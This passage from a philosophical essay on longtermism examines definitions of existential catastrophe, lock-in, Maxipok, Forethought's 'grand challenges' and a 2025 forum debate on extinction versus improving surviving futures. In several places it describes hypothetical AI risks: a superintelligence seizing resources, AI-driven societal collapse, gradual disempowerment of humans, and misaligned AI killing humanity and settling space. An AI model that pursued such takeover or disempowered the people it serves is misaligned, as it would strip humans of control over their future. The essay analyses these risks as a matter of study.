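The time of perils is a claim about survival and lock-in is a claim about quality, but both imply that this century is special because a period of danger or change will soon give way to stability. Some of the same technologies might bring about both, since a civilisation that could predict epidemics and spread to other stars would be harder to destroy and harder to reform. The two claims are still different, because a permanent tyranny could be very safe and a safe civilisation could keep changing its values. But someone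 who believes that humanity will soon become secure for millions of years can't reject lock-in merely because nothing in history has lasted that long.

### Events that cancel our efforts

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney models how both kinds of benefit fade. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, he compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics would have a very small chance of averting an existential catastrophe, and so of making a lasting difference.

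Tarsney uses the term "exogenous nullifying event" for a later event, independent of what we did, that wipes out the difference we made. A later disaster might kill everyone even if we prevent extinction now, and another civilisation might eventually take our place if we don't. Similarly, later generations might abandon a reform that we achieved or adopt one that we failed to achieve.

In the simplest version, let p be the probability that our money makes the difference, v the value of the difference per year, and r the chance per year of a nullifying event. The expected value of the money is

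∫₀^∞ p × v × e^(−rt) dt = p × v / r

Suppose the research has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a world that provides ten billion years of healthy life every year. Its expected benefit is then 0.01 years of healthy life annually until something cancels the effect. The total exceeds the 10,000 years from public health only if r is below one in a million. If v grew with the cube of time, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space, the total would be proportional to 1/r⁴, and a tenfold fall in r would make the research 10,000 times as valuable.

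Nobody knows r, so we should average the research's value across the possible rates. Averaging the rates themselves gives the wrong answer. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that r is one in 10,000, which would make the research worth 100 years of healthy life, and a 1 per cent chance that r is one in 100 million, which would make the research worth a million years. With v constant, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about 10,100 years, which is slightly better than public health. Using the average rate would give only about 101 years.

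As in the example of the fading reform, nearly all the expected value comes from the unlikely case in which the effect lasts. Tarsney finds that the argument for focusing on the far future mostly holds in his models if we simply maximise expected value. But on some views about how the world works, it holds only because of tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits. Someone who refuses to act on such small probabilities might reasonably choose the public health programmes over both pandemic research and an attempt to permanently improve humanity's values.

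## What a definition by drastic loss leaves out

If differences in quality can last, a definition that covers only drastic losses may leave out other losses that matter a great deal. "Drastic" can suggest that a loss is large, sudden or irreversible. Bostrom uses the word to mean large, and his definition lists permanence separately. But people tend to picture an existential catastrophe as having all three features, like an asteroid impact that kills everyone. Events that lack one of these features could still destroy much of the value of the future.

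### Many small losses

Suppose humanity makes a series of permanent mistakes, perhaps about who owns the stars or which beings have rights, and each one destroys 5 per cent of the value that remains. After fourteen mistakes, the fraction of value left is

0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49

If an event must destroy 50 per cent of expected value (the threshold α) to be an existential catastrophe, none of the fourteen mistakes comes close to qualifying. If α is 90 per cent, it would take 45 such mistakes to do as much damage as one existential catastrophe. Forethought asks why, once we worry about catastrophes other than extinction, we should worry only about the drastic ones.

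The definition can still apply if the mistakes are connected, because expected value reflects whatever is likely to follow an event. If the first mistake made the other thirteen inevitable, when nobody had expected them before, it alone would destroy 51 per cent of the expected value. The definition does not cover the losses if they are independent of one another. It also does not cover them if everyone expects them from the start, because the expected value is then already low and no single mistake reduces it much further.

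We could also treat the whole series as one event, since Greaves's inequality applies to anything that has a probability. But preventing just one of the fourteen mistakes would bring the total loss down to 49 per cent, below the threshold. That would avert an existential catastrophe while saving less than 3 per cent of the original value. Preventing the other thirteen as well would save another 49 per cent but avert no further catastrophe, so somebody who cared only about existential risk would have no reason to do it.

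### Slow losses

None of the standard definitions requires a catastrophe to be quick. Humanity could slide into what Bostrom calls permanent stagnation so slowly that nobody could say when it began. Even so, much of the writing about existential risk from AI describes sudden events, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources because it was told to make paperclips. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this kind of risk decisive and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

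Her example is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars that governments are too weak to stop. A healthier society might have recovered from the same attack.

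The expected-value definition handles gradual damage awkwardly. Suppose the future is worth 100 units if society survives and nothing if it permanently collapses. A severe shock is sure to come eventually, and each of five earlier disruptions adds ten percentage points to the probability that the shock will cause a permanent collapse. The disruptions lower the expected value from 100 to 50 in steps of 10, and even the last step destroys only 17 per cent of what remained. If the shock then causes a collapse, the collapse destroys the other 50 units and is the only event that counts as an existential catastrophe, although the disruptions had already done half the damage. Cotton-Barratt and Ord make a similar complaint about the extinction-only definition, under which the supervolcano is the catastrophe and the tyranny is not.

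Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as a defender of the decisive view. Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that are bad in sum. This seems to exclude the fourteen mistakes, but not necessarily slow processes, since a process that takes decades may still pass a point after which recovery is unrealistic, even if nobody notices at the time. Convergence Analysis also discusses whether an existential catastrophe has to be a specific event or look catastrophic.

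One objection to accumulative risk is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but a collapse is existential only if people can never rebuild, which the pandemic doesn't show.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that needs neither a trigger nor an AI system planning a takeover. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to paying for labour. If AI systems did nearly all the work, most people would lose their main source of income and much of their influence over what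 companies produce. A state that relied on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, making it harder for people to take back control.

In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich through investments or government payments, but almost all economic activity comes to serve purposes that have nothing to do with them. Their quality of life might never fall below today's level. Kulveit and colleagues still regard this as an enormous loss of potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its chosen ends. In the harsher version, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

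Whether relative disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe depends on what the AI systems did with the resources. If they were sentient and had excellent lives, someone who adds up everyone's welfare might think that little had been lost. If they felt nothing, nearly all the value of the future could be gone, even if people were comfortable and there had been no sudden disaster.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both gradual scenarios and points out that they both assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This is a substantial assumption, because mass unemployment and political conflict might slow AI development long before the damage became permanent.

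One definition Greaves considers can cover slow losses without picking out an event. It uses objective chances, and says an existential catastrophe has occurred between two dates if the expected value of the future has fallen by a large enough fraction over that time. Suppose humanity made one of the fourteen mistakes every decade, and each changed the chances only when it happened. If the required fraction, α, is 50 per cent, no single decade would contain an existential catastrophe, but the whole 140 years would. The drawback is that whether a catastrophe has occurred depends on the length of the period we examine.

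### Large but temporary losses

A loss can be as bad as extinction without lasting. In a case that Greaves calls "Short-lived astronomical suffering", a powerful sadist in the twenty-first century creates more people than we would expect to live in all the time after 2200, and all of them live in constant torture. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. If there are enough victims, the expected value of the future falls by as much as it would if humanity died out.

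Greaves's preferred definition excludes this case because it requires the loss to be permanent, but "permanent" has more than one meaning. Suppose the future from today onwards would have been worth 100 units, 99 of them after 2200, and the torture subtracts 100. Counted from today, the future is now worth nothing, and this loss is permanent in the sense that nothing later can undo the torture. But the future from 2200 onwards is still worth 99 units. The definition excludes the case only if "permanent" means that a large fraction of the remaining value is missing whatever date we count from.

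Greaves thinks the torture case is unrealistic, though she does not suggest that the torture would matter less than extinction. In her view, the dangers that worry people would all make things worse across the whole of the future, and a narrower definition helps us concentrate on them. We could narrow it further by requiring, for example, that the catastrophe result from badly managed technology. Each added condition makes the definition more informative, but also makes it cover fewer cases and depend on our beliefs about which dangers are real.

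How unrealistic the case seems depends partly on how we value the rest of the future. In a million-year future with a constant population, a century is one ten-thousandth of the total time. If each victim suffers as much as another person flourishes, a century of torture would need about 10,000 times the usual population to cancel out everything else. For someone who gives suffering a thousand times as much weight as happiness, ten times the usual population would be enough. For someone who expects humanity to face a 20 per cent risk of extinction every century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like ours, so four times the usual population would be enough. People with either view have more reason to drop the permanence condition.

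### Sudden gains

A definition based on loss also leaves out changes for the better. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that makes the expected value of the future much higher an existential eucatastrophe, using a word J. R. R. Tolkien coined for the sudden happy turn near the end of many fairy tales. They call the chance of such an event existential hope. Their main example is the origin of life, and they add multicellular life and intelligence, to the extent that these were not bound to appear anyway. Greaves suggests the industrial revolution as another possible example, and the successful settlement of space as a future one.

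Greaves requires the gain to be comparable to, or greater than, the expected value humanity already had, so the expected value must at least roughly double. She also mentions a stricter version, in which the gain must be many times the existing value. These roughly mirror her two suggestions for α, since reversing a loss of 50 per cent doubles the expected value and reversing a loss of 90 per cent multiplies it by ten.

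Greaves uses a simple model to show when existential hope is just another way of describing existential risk. Suppose that some development S would make the future far better, and that even a future without S would be far better than extinction. For example, the future might be worth 100 units with S, 1 unit without it, and 0 if humanity dies out. The table shows what happens at three probabilities of S.

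| Probability of S | Expected value now | If S happens | If S never happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | Rises about 91-fold | Falls by 9% |
| 30% | 30.7 | Rises about 3.3-fold | Falls by 97% |
| 99% | 99.0 | Rises by 1% | Falls by 99% |

When the probability of S is 30 per cent, S would be a eucatastrophe and its absence would be a catastrophe, so making S more likely both raises existential hope and reduces existential risk. At 99 per cent, S is close to what everyone already expects, so only its absence would be a large change. At 0.1 per cent, only its arrival would be a large change. But raising the probability of S by one percentage point adds 0.99 units of expected value in every row. In the top row, that gain would nearly double the expected value of the future, yet someone who looks only for existential catastrophes to prevent would overlook it.

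The distinction between risk and hope can also depend on what we count as an event. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement beyond Earth would be an event, but never founding one would not be, at least in the ordinary sense. Bostrom compares the future with the best that humanity could have reached, so on his definition failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord find this unnatural. If life never appears on a planet where it could have, they think it is clearer to say that a eucatastrophe failed to happen than to imagine a catastrophe that lasts for billions of years.

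Greaves points out that an event could be an existential catastrophe if it made space settlement much less likely. But a civilisation could also put off settlement generation after generation until the opportunity had gone. It would then lose most of what it could have achieved, without any single event destroying much of that potential.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord associate existential hope with efforts to make the world robustly prepared for whatever comes. Greaves finds the connection obscure, because if what comes is another danger, being prepared for it reduces existential risk. She leaves open whether we could realistically make any eucatastrophe more likely.

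### Complaints about the vocabulary

Some people would rather abandon the category than repair it. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, argues that rules of thumb are now built into the vocabulary and discourage people from estimating expected value. Arepo thinks Maxipok has come to resemble an absolute principle without anyone rigorously defending it. This is an impression of how people talk, and the post offers little evidence for it.

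Arepo also objects that the category is too broad. It could include a civilisation that lasted until the end of the universe but whose people were much less happy than we had hoped, or one that lived contentedly on Earth until the Sun died. If everyone came to believe that creating extra happy people has no value, and so nobody settled space, the spread of that belief would be an existential catastrophe. Arepo thinks that creating happy people does have value, but objects to a vocabulary that assumes it, and recommends asking separately how long the future will last and how good it will be.

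Arepo would also drop the word "unrecoverable". Most supposedly unrecoverable collapses and tyrannies would keep humanity on Earth, where it would die out much earlier than if it had spread through space. Most of the lost value would therefore come from early extinction. If "unrecoverable" means only that recovery is unlikely, almost any setback qualifies to some degree, and Arepo thinks even the 2008 financial crisis carried some risk of this kind. Setbacks differ in size, as hills and mountains do, so sorting them into categories works badly. Arepo would instead ask how much each event changes the chance that civilisation eventually reaches the stars.

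The chance of reaching the stars is a better measure for assessing collapses than tyrannies. Arepo concedes that a government that ruled the universe until the universe ended would not cause early extinction. We also couldn't learn from that chance whether the people who reached the stars were free or enslaved. Arepo treats welfare per person as a separate question, so comparing futures in which humanity survives requires another measure.

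In the comments on the post, a reader called Fai objected to the words "humanity" and "future people" because they can make readers forget about animals. Another reader, Pablo, quoted Ord's explanation that he focuses on humanity because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, not because only humans count. Fai replied that many readers never see such explanations, or still think mainly of humans after reading them.

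### What a threshold is for

Defenders of the category can reply that it directs attention to what cannot be undone. In *The Precipice*, Ord classifies existential catastrophes by what becomes locked in. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he gives the example of survivors who remain foragers for ever. People cannot learn from such a catastrophe and do better next time, as they can after an ordinary disaster, so they have to prevent it without having experienced one. A short list of irreversible dangers is also easier to use than an instruction to maximise expected value, since hardly anyone could predict how, for example, a new trade treaty would affect the next million years.

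But this argument supports caring about permanence, not ignoring small losses, since nobody could undo a permanent loss of 5 per cent either. A defender of a high threshold might add that attention is limited and that one enormous loss matters more than several small ones. Even then, we need to know how much we can reduce the risk of each. Making a permanent 5 per cent loss ten percentage points less likely saves an expected 0.5 per cent of the value of the future, the same as making a total loss half a percentage point less likely.

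### Grand challenges

Forethought would replace the aim of minimising existential risk with the less binary aim of avoiding bad lock-ins and improving any that do occur. It calls an event a "grand challenge" if the decisions surrounding it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 per cent. Its examples include the rights of digital beings, the governance of space, and the institutions in place when AI becomes able to do most human work. MacAskill and Moorhouse had already used the term in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) for developments, such as new weapons of mass destruction and dictatorships that rely on AI, that lead to important decisions that are hard to reverse.

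The new definition covers much of what a definition by drastic loss leaves out. If people could have decided otherwise, each of the fourteen mistakes would count as a grand challenge, because each changes the expected value by 50 times the minimum. The definition also applies to gains. And because it doesn't require permanence, it could cover a vast but temporary atrocity that somebody had a chance to prevent.

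It is still a threshold, and small losses below it can add up. About 1,400 permanent losses of 0.05 per cent would halve the value of the future, although none of them would be a grand challenge. This is less worrying than the original problem, because it is harder to believe that humanity will make 1,400 independent and permanent mistakes than that it will make fourteen. Whether something counts as a grand challenge also depends on how events are divided. If a treaty on space has ten clauses and each changes the expected value by 0.05 per cent, the treaty as a whole is a grand challenge even though no single clause is.

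A low threshold also includes decisions whose effects are very hard to judge. Most people who think the future will be good can agree that extinction would make it worse, but they may have no idea whether a rule for dividing up the stars would make the future 0.1 per cent better or 0.1 per cent worse. If we lowered the threshold to zero, the advice would be Bostrom's "do what is best".

It is also unclear how the definition applies to unlikely dangers. Ord puts the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 1,000 per century, so eliminating all of it for this century would raise the expected value of the future by no more than about 0.1 per cent, and eliminating only the asteroid risk would raise it by less. By today's probabilities, asteroids are probably not a grand challenge, but if astronomers found a large asteroid on course for the Earth, and engineers had some chance of deflecting it, deciding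 what to do would easily qualify. An impact that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe on any of the standard definitions, however unlikely it was beforehand.

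## Choosing between preventing extinction and improving surviving futures

People who want to help the distant future have to decide whether their next dollar or year of work should go towards making humanity's survival more likely or making the futures in which it survives better. Under Bostrom's Maxipok rule, people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

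### The argument for Maxipok

Beckstead reconstructs Bostrom's argument in six steps:

1. Humanity's future influence is, in expectation, astronomically large.
2. An influence that large gives the future an astronomical expected value.
3. With so much at stake, what matters most is maximising humanity's long-term potential.
4. Some of our actions can be expected to reduce existential risk by more than a ridiculously small amount.
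5. If maximising potential matters most and we can reduce existential risk by that much, then what we should do depends primarily on how our actions affect existential risk.
6. Therefore, what we should do depends primarily on how our actions affect existential risk.

Beckstead objects to step 5. He agrees that preventing extinction would be better than improving social norms in a way that makes the future a millionth better. But one problem being bigger than another is only weak evidence that we should work on it first. We also need to know how hard each problem is to solve and how much effort is already going into it. Suppose extinction threatens 20 per cent of the future's expected value and bad institutions threaten 5 per cent. If a project could remove either a thousandth of the extinction risk or a hundredth of the institutional problem, it would save 0.02 per cent of the expected value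 in the first case and 0.05 per cent in the second.

Beckstead would repair Bostrom's argument by replacing "reduce existential risk" in the last three steps with "change our development trajectory", which makes the conclusion more plausible but less specific. He still considered work on specific existential risks promising, but thought Bostrom's argument alone couldn't show that such work was the best option.

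### Existential impact and trajectory impact

To compare projects that affect both survival and quality, Forethought divides an action's value into two parts. Let x be the action and b a baseline in which we simply waste the time or money. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do x, and Kx is the expected value of the future if we do x and avoid catastrophe. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, x adds PxKx − PbKb, which we can rewrite as

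(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The term (Px − Pb)Kb is the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The term Px(Kx − Kb) is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better if catastrophe is avoided. Suppose a treaty would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80 to 81 per cent, and the value of the future if catastrophe is avoided from 0.1 to 0.101. Its existential impact is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001, and its trajectory impact is 0.81 × 0.001, or 0.00081.

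The formula omits anything that makes a catastrophe less bad. In a 2025 debate, MacAskill gave the example of ensuring that a misaligned AI creates a somewhat better future even if it kills us all. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, raising the value of what follows from 0 to 0.01 would add 0.002 in expected value, more than the value of the treaty.

Forethought then restates Maxipok as the claim that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best in overall impact is also close to near-best in existential impact. "Near-best" might mean 90 per cent of the maximum possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88 per cent. Dichotomy, the claim that almost all futures are either near-worthless or near-best whatever we do, would support this version of Maxipok, because there would be little to gain from trajectory impact.

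This version can be false even when someone following Maxipok would choose the best action. Suppose one project adds 10 units of value, all from reducing existential risk, and another adds 9.5 units, only 4 of them from reducing existential risk. The second project achieves 95 per cent of the maximum overall impact but only 40 per cent of the maximum existential impact, so this version is false. But someone who chose by existential impact alone would still pick the first project, which has the greatest overall impact.

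The precise version can also be true when following Maxipok would be disastrous. Suppose a world government would add 10 units of value by reducing existential risk but subtract 50 by making the future worse, while a vaccine programme would add 9.5 units by reducing existential risk and have no other effect. The precise version holds because the vaccine programme, the only near-best action overall, has 95 per cent of the maximum existential impact. But someone who simply minimised existential risk would choose the world government.

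### A strong world government

Forethought describes a similar choice in a case called Strong World Government, in which advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth. If countries form a strong world government, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1 per cent to zero. But the government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every future time.

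If we set the value of the future without the government at 1, Pb is 0.99, Px is 1 and Kx is 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1, or 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05), or −0.05. The government therefore lowers the expected value of the future by 0.04, but somebody following Maxipok would still support it because a 5 per cent loss is far too small to be an existential catastrophe. The two effects would cancel out if the permanent loss were 1 per cent.

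With other numbers, the government would be worth having. If the danger from bioweapons were 20 per cent, removing it would easily justify a 5 per cent loss. Removing a 1 per cent risk that recurred every century for ten centuries would also justify it, because humanity would otherwise have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving (0.99¹⁰). The government would also be worth having if its harmful effects had only a 10 per cent chance of being permanent and would otherwise soon fade. The expected loss would then be about 0.005, half the benefit of removing the 1 per cent risk.

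The case shows that reducing existential risk can make the future worse in expectation, but not how often real choices are like this. Anyone deciding whether to create such a government would have to estimate a permanent loss of a few per cent, which is much harder than agreeing that extinction would be terrible.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects to calling Maxipok false, because it is a heuristic and nobody should expect a heuristic to be right every time. He argues that we should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics the same people might reasonably use.

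Cotton-Barratt also thinks that the precise version is much stronger than the original. One suitable counterexample would make the precise version false, but he would want practical guidance for finding better things to do before giving up Maxipok. Forethought makes some suggestions, but he thinks it doesn't directly argue that people who pursued them would do better than those who followed Maxipok.

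Forethought's paper partly answers this. It also describes Maxipok as a rule of thumb, and limits the precise claim to the highest-stakes decisions. If there are only a few such decisions, a rule that is usually right could still cause an enormous loss by being wrong once. The paper's replacement for Maxipok, to avoid bad lock-ins and improve the others, suggests what to look for but doesn't provide the comparison Cotton-Barratt asks for. To provide it, someone would have to show that people can usually tell which lock-ins are bad.

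Maxipok can also be hard to apply. A reader of MacAskill and Assadi's summary, *Against Maxipok*, points out that we may not know how to reduce existential risk. Two people following Maxipok could work against each other, for example, if one tried to stop AI development and the other continued it in the hope of solving alignment before less careful people build something dangerous.

### Proposals for improving what lasts

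Some of Forethought's proposals would change when lock-in happens. Countries could agree to regulate AI or limit the computing power used to develop it, which would give people more time to think before AGI arrives. Treaties on space or digital rights could expire unless governments renewed them. A temporary ban on claiming resources beyond Earth could prevent whoever is most powerful today from dividing them up.

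Other proposals aim to improve what gets locked in. Forethought suggests distributing power over AGI so that no country or company dominates, encouraging people to explore and debate moral questions before lock-in, and making sure humble and morally motivated people design any lasting institutions. AI systems might eventually help with this debate by producing new arguments.

Most people would agree that would-be dictators shouldn't design permanent institutions, but they would disagree about who is humble and morally motivated. In the 2025 debate, Tyler John, an AI researcher and philanthropic adviser, described trajectory changes as long-term power grabs by people with particular values, a view he called cynical and oversimplified. His description seems unfair to proposals that would only delay a decision, but it fits proposals to choose who decides.

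The proposals can also conflict with survival or with each other. Distributing power widely might prevent a permanent dictatorship but make it harder to control bioweapons, the reverse of the choice in Strong World Government. A treaty that expires unless governments renew it protects future people from a bad rule but also lets them abandon a good one. Delay is a safer proposal by Bostrom's reasoning, since postponing space settlement by a few decades sacrifices comparatively little value. But delay helps only if people use the time well or the extra time makes a better decision more likely.

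### The 2025 debate

From 17 to 23 March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum debated the statement that, "on the margin", it is better to spend effort on "reducing the chance of our extinction" than on "increasing the value of futures where we survive". In *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week*, Tremlett (2025) invited users to place themselves on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement and explain why.

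The notes in the forum's *Discussion Thread* define "on the margin" as where the next talented person or funder with no existing preference would do the most good. "Our" refers to intelligent life originating on Earth, including digital minds. Increasing the value of surviving futures means increasing it in ways other than reducing the risk of extinction.

The voters chose to take part, and they came from a forum where many people already cared about the distant future, so we can't infer the views of philosophers, the public or even the average Forum user from their votes. The reasons they gave are more useful. Tremlett also hosted a written discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, in which users could question five invited participants.

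### How likely is extinction?

The participants disagreed widely about the probability of extinction, partly because they disagreed about what counts as extinction. Under the debate's wording, intelligent life from Earth would survive if an AI killed all humans and built its own civilisation. A user called finm put the risk of extinction this century at much less than 1 per cent because it is hard to imagine an AI catastrophe that leaves no AI behind.

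MacAskill suggested asking instead about a point of no return. One example is a disaster this century that kills humans and most other mammals, after which no species capable of advanced technology ever evolves again. He tentatively gave such an outcome a probability of 1 to 5 per cent. Andreas Mogensen thought an engineered pandemic might be the most important danger, because it could kill humanity and leave most other life unharmed. He found it plausible that human-like technological culture would be very unlikely to evolve a second time, whereas Forethought thinks it more likely than not that it would evolve again.

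Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global halt to advanced AI development, thought AI successors probably wouldn't matter morally, and he therefore counted their takeover as extinction. He put the risk of a misaligned AI wiping out the biosphere this century at about 90 per cent unless governments enforce a moratorium. Tremlett agreed that a world containing only unconscious AI should count as extinction. In the *Discussion Thread*, one participant objected that people who disagree about which beings matter would then disagree about which futures count as extinction.

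These estimates imply very different priorities. If extinction risk is 1 per cent, eliminating it raises the expected value of the future by about 1 per cent, as would a permanent 1 per cent improvement in quality. If the risk is 90 per cent, eliminating it multiplies the expected value by ten, assuming the futures we save are as good as those that would have survived anyway. People who thought they disagreed about the importance of quality may have disagreed about how likely AI is to cause extinction.

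### Neglectedness and tractability

A problem is neglected if few people or resources are devoted to it, and tractable if extra work would make much progress. A user called OscarD suggested that preventing extinction is more tractable than improving the quality of the distant future, because more people want to do it and so the work has more allies, but that work on quality is more neglected for the same reason.

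MacAskill agreed and thought neglectedness mattered more. The US government values preventing one statistical death at about $10 million, so reducing everybody's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 a person, or $3.4 trillion for a population of about 340 million (MacAskill said "over $1 trillion"). He didn't expect governments to spend that much, but he thought they would spend more as the dangers became clearer, whereas he expected hardly anyone to pay to ensure that people use other star systems well.

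Christopher Clay, another user, doubted that the official figure reflects what the public wants, since governments spend far more to save a life through air safety than through disease prevention. Tremlett added that officials designed the figure for much smaller decisions, so we can't use it to estimate the value of avoiding extinction. These are good objections to the trillion-dollar figure, but MacAskill needs only the weaker claim that people care more about staying alive than about distant galaxies.

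The size of the advantage depends on how quickly the benefits of extra spending diminish. Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on preventing extinction and $10 million on improving surviving futures. Suppose also that each doubling of spending on preventing extinction adds 0.1 per cent to the expected value of the future, and each doubling of spending on improving surviving futures adds 0.01 per cent. An extra $10 million for improving surviving futures would double that spending and add 0.01 per cent. The same amount would increase spending on preventing extinction by only 1 per cent and add about 0.0014 per cent. But if doubling the spending on improving surviving futures added only 0.001 per cent, the extra money would do more good preventing extinction.

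Several voters thought that work on quality was about this intractable. MacAskill replied that we know too little about unexplored areas to be confident that nothing in them would work, and that it would be surprising if every kind of work on quality failed. The history of work on AI takeover and engineered pathogens persuaded him most. A decade earlier, he had been very sceptical of work on AI takeover, and there was almost nowhere to donate or find a job. By 2025, dozens of organisations worked on these risks.

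The history of these fields is encouraging, but we remember them because they grew, and we hear less about fields that didn't. Having more organisations also shows that a field can absorb money and talent, but not that it has made catastrophe less likely.

It is also unclear how neglected work on improving surviving futures is. One voter pointed out that the left, environmentalists and libertarians all want to steer humanity in a better direction. Another replied that these groups mostly assume the world will continue to work as it has for the past 50 years, and that far fewer people are planning for life after AGI. John noted that powerful people compete fiercely for control, but rarely for control of the distant future. He therefore provisionally favoured changes that would redistribute power only later, because today's powerful people would have less reason to resist them.

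### Predictable effects

Even if a project is tractable and neglected, we need to be able to foresee its effects. Beckstead thought this might be easier for existential risks, because we can list the main dangers and study how to reduce each one. Lasting improvements in quality could take countless forms, and we often can't recognise them in advance. Nobody could have predicted the long-term effects of Jesus's life. People at the time could tell that the US Constitution might have lasting effects, but they would have struggled to say which clauses would improve the distant future.

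Beckstead concluded that people who are bad at predicting something shouldn't rely on specific predictions about it. He therefore thought that broad approaches, such as better education, parenting, science and political systems, might be the best ways to improve quality. These could produce many small improvements that nobody planned. However, claiming that better schools will improve the next million years still requires assumptions about their indirect effects, whose size is extremely hard to estimate. Bostrom replied that Maxipok doesn't favour narrow projects either. Better education might also be a good way to reduce existential risk.

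Mogensen raised the worry that changes in quality will fade, whereas extinction is permanent and survival might be too if the time of perils is brief. He asked whether the case for improving quality therefore depends on lock-in happening soon. MacAskill said he considered lock-in this century quite a bit more likely than extinction. He also compared the effects of today's choices to billiard balls striking one another, since a law on digital rights might not last but could affect a later decision that does. Mogensen was inclined to think extinction at least as likely as lock-in, though he said he hadn't thought about it much. The billiards comparison also suggests that such indirect effects are hard to predict, because a ball's path becomes less certain with each collision.

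### Moral disagreement

Some voters preferred work on preventing extinction because people with different values can support it. One wrote that a vision of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad today, so we should hesitate to impose our own. Another answered that if we should expect the future to look bad by our standards, we have less reason to make sure it happens. But someone can be unsure which future is best and still think our descendants are likely to make a good one, provided they survive and remain free to change course.

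Work to prevent extinction also faces moral objections. Several voters gave priority to preventing suffering, and some expected the future to contain more bad than good, which would make Kb negative and survival harmful in expectation. These voters could still support making that future less bad.

Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, held a view summed up in the slogan "Make people happy, not make happy people". He saw no benefit in creating happy people for their own sake, so he valued preventing extinction mainly because it would save billions of people from dying. He gave priority to improving the lives of those who would exist later if humanity survives, since the number of people and other beings whose welfare matters could be astronomical. MacAskill objected that our actions also change who exists, so improving the future wouldn't benefit particular future people. St Jules replied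 that on some person-affecting views, it is better to create a happier person than a less happy one, even though creating either is no better than creating neither.

Mogensen argued against the idea that creating happy people is neutral. The table shows the welfare of four possible people in four outcomes, with a dash where a person never exists.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
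|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | – |

B seems better than A, because it replaces a miserable life with two good ones. B and C seem equally good, because both contain three people with welfare of 5, 2 and 2. C and D contain the same people, and a utilitarian would think D at least as good as C. (Mogensen wrote that D contains more welfare, but both totals are 9. The argument needs only that D is no worse, and we could raise the 6 to satisfy someone who minds the inequality.) So D seems better than A. But D differs from A only by adding a happy person, which doesn't make an outcome better if creating happy people is neutral. Anyone who holds that view must therefore reject one of these steps, and Mogensen thought it absurd to deny that B is better than A.

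St Jules suggested that how we rank outcomes could depend on which other outcomes are available, so we couldn't combine separate comparisons in this way. Mogensen replied that outcomes can come about without anyone choosing them, and then there is no set of options for the ranking to depend on. St Jules answered that he might apply the same rules to any set of possible outcomes, even if no one was choosing between them.

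If creating happy people is neutral, there is a strong case for prioritising the quality of surviving futures over preventing extinction. If it is good, survival may also have astronomical value, and we still have to compare how much we can improve the odds of survival with how much we can improve the quality of the future. MacAskill was unsure how much extra value a larger population creates. He was reluctant to swap a guaranteed utopia for a 10 per cent chance of one 20 times as large and a 90 per cent chance of extinction, a gamble that someone who thinks value is proportional to size would accept. He also found the alternatives "really problematic" and said he had no positive view that excited him.

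### Work that serves both aims

Some people rejected the need to choose between the two aims. In *jackva's quick takes*, the user argued that few projects are predictably better for one aim than the other, so settling the question would change little. He also worried that publicly weighing extinction against other losses would alienate people whose support both causes need.

AI safety is the clearest example of work that is hard to classify. MacAskill argues that it is mainly about who guides the future, not about preventing extinction in the relevant sense, because humans would survive most AI takeovers and the AI systems would settle space in almost all of them. Colbourn, who expected the AI systems to have no moral value, would count the same research as preventing extinction. John suggested that it might be clearer to ask whether to focus on keeping humans in control of AI or on making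 sure they use that control well.

In his reply to Beckstead, Bostrom suggested that people with different priorities might also agree to work towards a civilisation we could trust to resolve moral uncertainty where possible, and to find mutually beneficial compromises where it isn't. Such a civilisation would probably be both better at avoiding disasters and better to live in.

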